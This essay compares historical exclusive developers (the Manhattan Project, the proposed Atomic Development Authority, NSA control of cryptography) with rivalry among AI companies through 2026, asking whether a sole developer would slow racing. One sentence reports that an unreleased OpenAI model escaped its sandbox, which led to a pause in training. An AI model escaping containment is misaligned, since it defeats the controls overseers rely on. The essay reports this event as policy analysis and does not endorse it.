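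Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he feared a German one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote 40 years later, he recalls that he no longer had a reason to be there once the Germans had evidently given up on building a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The security service had falsely accused him, in a dossier, of planning to spy for the Soviets. Its chief at Los Alamos conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues could not discuss his argument. The project continued and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

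### Why the project did not slow down

The war with Japan is the most obvious explanation. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before Alsos reached Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan. Rotblat remembered colleagues who stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives. The war gave the project a strong reason to hurry, but Japan's own bomb programme had made little progress and was not a competitor that might finish first.

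Officials also had to account for about $2 billion in spending. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring a relentless investigation. Continuing for that reason looks like the sunk-cost error of persisting because of money already spent. Officials also had a sounder reason to continue, because most of the plants were already built and finishing the work would cost far less than starting it had.

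Momentum among the scientists is harder to measure. The reason Rotblat heard most often for continuing was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers, and he thought most had no moral doubts. None of these motives required a rival, though Rotblat was relying on old conversations, so his ranking may be unreliable.

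The coming rivalry with Moscow did involve a race. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The recollection is credible because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. President Truman also wanted the test result by the time he met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945.

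One project is not enough evidence to tell which reason mattered most. If it was Moscow, a new rival had replaced Germany. If it was any of the others, the pressure to hurry came from within the project. Either way, work did not pause when the original rival was gone. Advocates of exclusivity can fairly reply that this was a wartime weapons programme with orders to finish quickly.

The project's secrecy also made it less safe. People received only the information they needed for their own tasks, a practice called compartmentalisation. Quist traces this practice to civilian science administrators, who wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. Compartmentalisation significantly delayed the work in at least one case, and it reportedly almost caused a criticality accident, an uncontrolled chain reaction, at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Proposals such as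 MAGIC, which would compartmentalise research for the sake of safety, may create similar risks.

### Four years as the only atomic power

The U.S. Congress turned the wartime arrangement into a peacetime monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, while admitting that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. With small exceptions for research, only the commission could legally own plants that made fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

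The Act also covered knowledge. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but Congress found no workable way to separate the two. News of Soviet spying early in 1946 strengthened the case for strict control. The final law created a category called Restricted Data, which covered almost everything about atomic weapons, fissile material and atomic power. Such information was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Quist notes that Congress has never imposed such controls on any other subject.

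The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that the American monopoly slowed development. Physicists had discussed this much more powerful weapon since 1942, but it had a low priority after the war, when many scientists went back to their universities. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, and the United States tested one in November 1952. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the Soviet test as the stimulus. However, nobody had a workable design until 1951, so an earlier programme might have made little progress.

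The United States kept building atomic bombs despite its monopoly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, almost all of them American. The lack of an atomic rival may have delayed the next, more dangerous technology, but fear of Soviet armies still gave the government a reason to build up its stockpile.

The laboratory also did not become careful when the wartime race ended. In August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core at Los Alamos and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a reflecting shell partly open above the same core when the screwdriver slipped, and he also died. The laboratory forbade such experiments by hand only after this second accident. Two accidents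 prove little about a whole programme, but no rival was rushing either man, which suggests that dangerous habits formed during a race may continue after it ends.

### Britain and the Soviet Union break the monopoly

Britain had merged its own bomb effort into the American one during the war, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill that cooperation would continue. The 1946 Act ended that cooperation, which delayed Britain by some years but also gave it a reason to produce weapons independently. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, partly because they did not want to depend on the United States, and British scientists returning from Los Alamos brought much of the necessary knowledge. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States agreed to share weapons information again.

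The Soviet Union had begun its own programme during the war and sped it up after Hiroshima. It had spies at Los Alamos, most importantly Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and its first bomb closely copied an American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Even with stolen drawings, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium.

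The American government was also poor at judging its own lead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that America could not monopolise the raw materials, but Groves thought the Soviets might need 20 years. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. This is a problem for plans in which a leading country uses part of its lead to work on safety, since the country has to know roughly how long its lead is.

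### A second laboratory inside the monopoly

Until 1952 Los Alamos designed every American nuclear weapon. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow and too cautious about the hydrogen bomb, and he campaigned for a competing laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers objected that a second laboratory would divide scarce talent. The Air Force supported Teller and considered sponsoring a laboratory itself, and the Commission gave in. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

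Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb eight weeks later, so it had not needed a domestic competitor to finish the work. Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, largely failed. The new laboratory then looked for designs that Los Alamos considered too ambitious. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a warhead light enough for a submarine-launched missile. The Los Alamos representative made a more cautious offer, and Livermore got the work, as a company might win a customer by promising more than its rival.

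The case for Livermore rested on error-checking as well as speed. A laboratory with no equal has no outsiders competent to find its mistakes, and in later decades Livermore and Los Alamos reviewed each other's weapons. The government owned both laboratories and could have ordered them to slow down, which it could not have done to the Soviets. It chose to have two because it wanted faster progress. A legal monopoly therefore did not guarantee a single team, or even a government that wanted one.

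### The Atomic Development Authority

In 1946 the United States also proposed handing its monopoly to an international body. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted for the State Department that March, held that inspecting national programmes would not be enough. One problem, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article on the plan, was that inspectors might not know enough to recognise new threats. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's fissionable raw materials, run the mines and refineries, and be the only organisation allowed to do work with military uses, including weapons research.

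This is the closest historical precedent for the MAGIC consortium. States would have kept their power stations and civilian research, and the Authority would have supplied them with "denatured" material that could not be made into bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible. People believed then that it was, so the distinction between dangerous and permitted work was based partly on a mistake that scientists discovered only later.

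The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's reactors and plants among several countries, so that no one state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. This might have reassured states deciding whether to join. But several governments would then have had plants on their soil to seize, so a new race could have started from a more advanced position than the old one.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, revised it to return mining and refining to private industry and to demand swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself from punishment. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, long before America gave up any bombs.

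Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed the order. States would first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The Security Council veto would remain. The plan included a committee to ensure compliance, but no international owner of mines and plants.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side was left exposed. If the United States had walked out after the survey of the Soviet Union, it would have kept its bombs and learned where Soviet uranium and factories were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the Soviets could have waited until America had destroyed its bombs, then obstructed inspection while continuing their own programme. An earlier State Department plan had reduced the problem by letting later stages start before earlier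 ones were complete, but no schedule could remove the danger without some trust.

The dispute over the veto received more attention than it deserved. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, and a vote at the United Nations would hardly have determined whether anyone made that threat. But the Soviet Union had reason to fear a body in which it would usually be outvoted, and Baruch made the issue a test of good faith. In December 1946, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers understood as a veto.

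Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the attempt fail. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust of each other had grown since early 1945. By mid-1946 the Americans had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviets were largely doing the same. A different schedule or a compromise on the veto might therefore have changed nothing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the early 1970s, opens by observing that the attempt failed and the arms race followed. However, both countries had continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks.

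Weaker measures lasted longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear material without owning it, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most states promised not to build weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to superintelligent AI, suggests that one powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The nuclear record supports this on the spread of weapons to more countries but is less reassuring about racing. The American and Soviet arsenals together passed 10,000 weapons by 1959, and the agency had no power over either.

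### Cryptography, where outsiders needed only paper

Cryptography became exclusive without a comparable statute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most of the Americans who worked on the subject, and GCHQ did the same in Britain. The agencies competed with foreign code-makers, but for a long time hardly anyone outside government tried to match their research. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes former NSA director Bobby Ray Inman as saying that drug dealers were the only early buyers of encryption besides governments.

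Public-key cryptography, the most important discovery of the period, shows how an exclusive developer can neither use nor publish a result. With an older kind of cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key and have to exchange it safely beforehand. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a related private key can read it. James Ellis of GCHQ proposed the idea in 1970, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and their colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found another. GCHQ did not reveal the work until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Cocks explains in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that GCHQ considered the method too expensive to use at the time, and he agrees with that judgment.

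University researchers made the same discovery a few years later without access to the secret work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principle in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a method called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. It is essentially the method Cocks had found. They expected that companies would need to protect their computers and that the government would not provide the means. Inman admitted that his agency had not yet noticed this demand. Exclusivity had slowed the use of the technology largely because the organisations that had it were not competing for customers.

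### Threats, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that was about to host talks on the new methods, warning that publishing such work might break arms export laws. Inman later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court convicted him, the university could neither pay his fine nor go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers himself that October, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, and no one was prosecuted. The MIT researchers had offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

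Patent law gave the government stronger control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it could forbid inventors to disclose inventions they had funded themselves. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed it, and the Patent Office did not tell him why it had issued the order, when it would end or how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received another order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders caused an uproar, and the government lifted them within the year.

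The agency had been divided over the secrecy order on the scrambler. Its research and communications-security branches opposed the order, according to an internal history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One official wrote that so much of the technology was public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The branch that intercepted foreign messages wanted secrecy anyway. Congress had created the power to issue such orders for an emergency, and it was still in force decades after that emergency ended. Investigators for the U.S. Congress later concluded that the whole system of secrecy orders had grown up in wartime and operated without peacetime scrutiny.

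Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. It had no chance, because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to free trade from Pentagon controls, and the First Amendment made it hard to stop academics from speaking. Withholding funding was another possible way to restrict research, but the NSA had already approved the government grant that Rivest used for RSA. The agency's historian later complained that the grant proposal was too general for anyone to "spot the threat".

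The remaining option was cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a committee of five, of whom the agency chose only two, but did not have to accept the result. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

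By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to only two, and it settled both cases with their authors. Wallerstein attributes this record partly to unusual conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewers were experts. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage. Clearing about 44 harmless papers does not show that the system could have stopped a dangerous one. The arrangement lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

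Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA lost less intelligence than he had feared because foreign governments and others adopted the new methods slowly. Looking back, he said, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make strong protection available. By then, thieves had stolen parts of the design of the American F-35 fighter. Much earlier, a National Academy of Sciences review had similarly concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and ultimately weaken American technology, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

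One episode also shows why outsiders did not trust the agency to protect public security. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the American standard for banks and businesses. The NSA wanted to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so searching every key became 256 times easier than with 64 bits. In 1979 Inman publicly called the allegation that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard "totally false". Declassified documents show that this was misleading at best. The NSA was responsible both for protecting American communications and for reading foreign ones, and it gave up some of that protection to make reading easier, without telling the people affected.

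### How much the physical bottleneck mattered

The atomic monopoly ended after four years, while the agencies' hold on cryptography lasted about 25. One would expect the atomic monopoly to have lasted longer, because an atomic bomb requires uranium, reactors or enrichment plants, and thousands of workers, whereas a few mathematicians could discover public-key cryptography with pencils and paper.

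The difference was how much outsiders wanted to enter the field. Hiroshima showed every government that the bomb worked, and the Soviet Union was willing to spend almost anything to get one. Few people outside government cared about ciphers until computers and telephone lines began carrying commercial secrets. After that, the agencies could not keep the field to themselves. A long period without challengers may therefore be weak evidence that an exclusive arrangement would survive a determined one.

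The physical bottleneck had a larger effect on what happened after the first breach. New nuclear states followed the Soviet Union one at a time (Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964) because each needed its own plants and material. These are large enough to find and inspect, which made later controls possible. In cryptography, a single publication made the idea available to everyone, and no inspector could have taken it back. A survey in 1994 counted almost 2,000 encryption products from 33 countries.

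Frontier AI has features of both cases. Training the largest models takes many specialised chips, but a finished model is a file, and a better training method can fit in a short paper. AI's value is also as obvious to outsiders as the bomb's was after Hiroshima, so a sole developer should not expect the decades of little outside interest that the code-breakers had.

People may also publish secrets for reasons other than money or military power. Hellman later regretted how he had decided to fight the NSA, though he thought he would still have done most of the same things. He had told himself that he would never have more influence on society. A documentary about the Manhattan Project later troubled him because the project's scientists seemed to have decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. Some proposals would share profits with excluded researchers, but this would not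 satisfy a researcher's wish to be the person who made the discovery.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Critics object to the policies that the nuclear comparison seems to support, though they do not dispute that AI could be dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe, who defend studying the nuclear case, list many differences between the two fields. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear research, whereas private companies lead in AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. The economic value of atomic energy was uncertain in 1946, so closing the field cost businesses little. AI is already used throughout the economy, and much more of the knowledge is public.

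Nuclear weapons and AI differ in two further ways that directly affect racing. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, so both sides in a nuclear race can reach a point where they could stop building. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI. Accidents with a bomb are also easier to prevent than accidents with an adaptive AI system. An exclusive AI developer would therefore need to hold its position longer than the atomic powers did and solve a harder safety problem in the meantime.

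Some differences between 1946 and today favour cooperation, however. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests were less completely opposed. The negotiators of 1946 also faced a war-ravaged dictatorship whose archives are still only partly open. Because this is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe advise learning from how the participants reasoned rather than from the outcome. The failure of Baruch's plan shows what can go wrong with an international developer, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is to fail.

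Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts one part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies alone decide whether to release systems that might eventually harm millions. She thinks this similarity rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear arsenal has no equivalent of a public release. The harm from a released AI model would usually come later, through the many people who use it, so guarding one site or one launch decision would not be enough.

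She also argues that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, while officials who invoke the Manhattan Project usually want speed. The congressional commission that recommended such a programme described it as "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current contest "Manhattan Project 2". They are right about the history, since Roosevelt's government concentrated the work in one project to get the bomb sooner.

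## What the record of AI companies shows

OpenAI also began with a reference to the Manhattan Project. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. The message is in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it.

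### The rival that Google's lead produced

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and employed many of the field's best researchers. The prospect of one dominant developer did not deter Altman and Musk, who took Google's advantage as their reason to start OpenAI. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, argued in 2016 that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which is nearly the opposite of the case for a sole developer.

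The new rivalry made both sides hurry. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all his recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by at least $100,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wanted OpenAI to work with great urgency and produce a significant result within six to nine months.

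OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Altman's draft of the launch announcement said that having no financial obligations would let it concentrate on benefiting people. But keeping up with Google took more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. OpenAI had set out to be something like the cautious public entrant in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but the cost of competing turned it into another commercial developer.

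Google's lead did discourage one of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk. He wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google, and he left its board the next month. That December he put its chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change at zero, "not 1%". The other founders carried on and released ChatGPT four years later. Google's lead was therefore not large enough to make a rival give up, even though catching up looked hopeless to a well-informed investor.

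These letters are good evidence of what the founders told one another, but not of what would have happened without Google's lead. Facebook and Apple were already bidding for the same researchers, so the field might have become crowded anyway. The letters also contain nothing from DeepMind about its intentions, and a story about a dangerous competitor was useful for recruiting.

### How distrust turns colleagues into competitors

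By 2017 the founders also feared one another. OpenAI (2024), in a timeline written for its legal fight with Musk, reports that he demanded most of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive while they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk's own email of 13 September describes a milder arrangement, in which he would control the company at first but expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

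Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not believe Musk would give up control. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk ended the discussion within minutes. He founded his own developer, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

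Former OpenAI employees also founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues who disagreed with its leaders about how to develop powerful models responsibly, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but Altman returned within days, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that it would be protected from short-term commercial pressure without any ban on competitors. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

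The steps are much the same each time. A researcher close to the leading developer comes to think its head is reckless or too powerful. Staying would help that leader win, and leaving the field would remove a cautious voice, so starting a company looks like the responsible choice. Investors will fund it because the researcher already knows how to build a frontier model. Each new company then adds to the competition that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, said they feared.

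Money and ambition could explain much of this without any concern for safety. The evidence on money is mixed. OpenAI's first researchers earned about $275,000 a year plus Y Combinator stock, although one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. Yet Brockman and Sutskever admitted in 2017 that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motive. One reader of *OpenAI email archives* suspects that Musk would have found a reason to build AGI himself no matter who ran Google, because people like him want to do the most important thing and think they can do it best.

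Why people leave to start rivals matters for the design of a sole developer. If they leave because they distrust the director, a developer with credible limits on the director's power would lose fewer of them. Better governance would do little to keep ambitious researchers, and only a ban would stop them from setting up elsewhere. The record isn't enough to separate the two motives, because somebody who wants to run a laboratory will also find it easy to distrust the person running it now.

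### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The number of developers could also fall because some choose to stop competing. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that late AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A draft announcement from 2019 went further and said that OpenAI was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

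This would be a voluntary route to exclusivity if every other developer made the same promise. Its weakness is that OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met. It would have to decide that a competitor shares its values, takes safety seriously and is likely to succeed soon, while believing that it could still win itself. OpenAI is unlikely to see founders who left because they distrusted it as the right people to help. It would also have to estimate the leader's chance of success from outside, because the leader's progress is partly secret.

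In 2026 it was unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still held. The Charter was still on the company's website in June, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, set out five principles and did not mention stepping aside. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is closer to a common rule than to leaving the race. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which is a reasonable reading of the omission, though the company had not formally withdrawn the clause. The same report quotes Altman comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have.

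OpenAI has never announced that the trigger for assisting another project was met. By the autumn of 2026, some people would have said it was, because Anthropic led on some measures. But OpenAI led on others. The clause was written for a situation with one clear leader. When two companies are only a few weeks apart, each can regard itself as the project that deserves assistance.

### Mergers made in order to compete

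In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google told staff and investors that the merger, the largest between frontier laboratories, would speed up its progress.

Google Brain and DeepMind had competed inside Google for years. Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 chips from Brain for its Go-playing program, and that large jobs at Brain used up the computing quotas of people at DeepMind. Although Google owned both labs, it did not combine them into one team until competition from an outside rival pushed it to.

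Musk similarly wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla in 2018 because he saw no other way to match Google's money. The closest case to a merger for safety was in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors, who had just dismissed Altman, reportedly approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about combining the two companies. He declined. No leading developer has yet given up its independence for the sake of safety, though a handful of cases can't prove that none ever would, and antitrust law may have discouraged some from trying.

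### What developers have done with a lead

Google invented much of the technology behind large language models, which Siegler thinks should have given it a head start of years. It had a capable chatbot by 2021 but opened one to the public only in 2023, after ChatGPT's success. Google hurried once a rival appeared, which supports the first step in the argument for exclusivity. Its earlier delay also fits Arrow's replacement effect, since a chatbot threatened the search business that funded the rest of the company. Google may therefore have waited more to protect its income than to protect the public.

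Anthropic had a clearer safety motive in 2022. By its own account, it trained the first version of its Claude model that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This fits the view that a lead lets a developer hold back until competitors catch up. However, Anthropic was then a small company without an established product, so it had less to lose by waiting than it would later.

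In the best-known recent case, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. On 9 June, less than ten weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

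The restriction gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, but Anthropic gave up sales to impose it. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If that estimate is right, Anthropic used perhaps a third of its lead on the restriction. Only the release was delayed. Development continued, and the June announcement introduced another new model, Claude Mythos 5.

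Anthropic may have stopped waiting because rivals were getting close or because the safeguards were ready, but it is hard to say. Only the second reason would have applied to a sole developer, which might have waited longer. It would also have had fewer outsiders with comparable models to check whether its fears were justified.

OpenAI slowed down that summer without a comfortable lead. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This is some evidence against the claim that competitors make a pause impossible. But the pause did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for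 the company's new Astra model was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

That shortage may also explain the summer's restraint. Siegler notes that cynics saw the restraint as a way to shut out competitors, to control spending before the companies sold shares, or to cope with a lack of computing power. Companies short of chips have a reason to hold models back whatever they think about safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed, because there is no similar company with the same fears and spare chips to compare them with.

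### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September the heads of the leading companies began asking for a slowdown that would include their rivals. Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause. Days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He said AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

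The first formal result, the White House Accord, was much weaker. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. The accord did not limit speed, so in Gan's model the race continues.

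In November, OpenAI proposed a limit on AI models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They did not ask for a sole developer, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

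Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that perplexity was enough. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached its limit could put more effort into that stage and keep improving its models.

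Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue despite the limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. On that estimate, the limit would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' models, and those companies would probably work harder on the second stage if it were the only way to make progress.

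By early December the companies had therefore agreed more on the need for a common rule than on its content, but they had begun to publish the information such a rule would require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. It expects its figures to change if developers coordinate, so by its own account rivals affect how it works now.

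### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics noticed that the companies asking for a slowdown were the ones leading the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators, because regulators can impose serious penalties.

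Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leading companies' power just as other firms were trying to catch up. The large developers added to the suspicion by asking for an antitrust exemption for talks about pacing. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, since cartels use such agreements to raise prices. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

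A rule's effect on competition depends on which companies it slows. A cap on the most capable models holds back the leaders first, and a company three months behind would catch up in about three months if it kept its pace. A leader that cared only about its market position would have reason to oppose such a cap. Costly audits and licences favour large companies over small ones, because large companies can afford them more easily. Chen (2026) makes this complaint about the accord in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, though a voluntary accord puts no costs on companies that haven't signed it. The complaint would be stronger if Congress made the accord law.

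The critics are right that the companies' motives can't settle the matter, and a government that wanted a cap could set one without letting the leading companies write the terms. The objection that regulation protects incumbents applies more strongly to exclusivity, because a law creating a sole developer would deliberately protect one incumbent, while a common rule might protect several only as a side effect.

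### Whether rivals also make each other safer

Amodei says Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that others would have to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, giving one developer exclusive control would remove a competitive pressure that benefits the public.

The exchange over perplexity is a small example. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanking OpenAI for revealing "more than Anthropic did". Within days of that article, Anthropic had published its own curve. Safety policies spread similarly. Anthropic adopted a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for stronger models, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December,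 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so imitation explains only part of their spread.

Rivals can also test each other's work, as the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos did. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including unflattering findings about both. A sole developer could hire outside testers, but few of them would have experience building frontier models.

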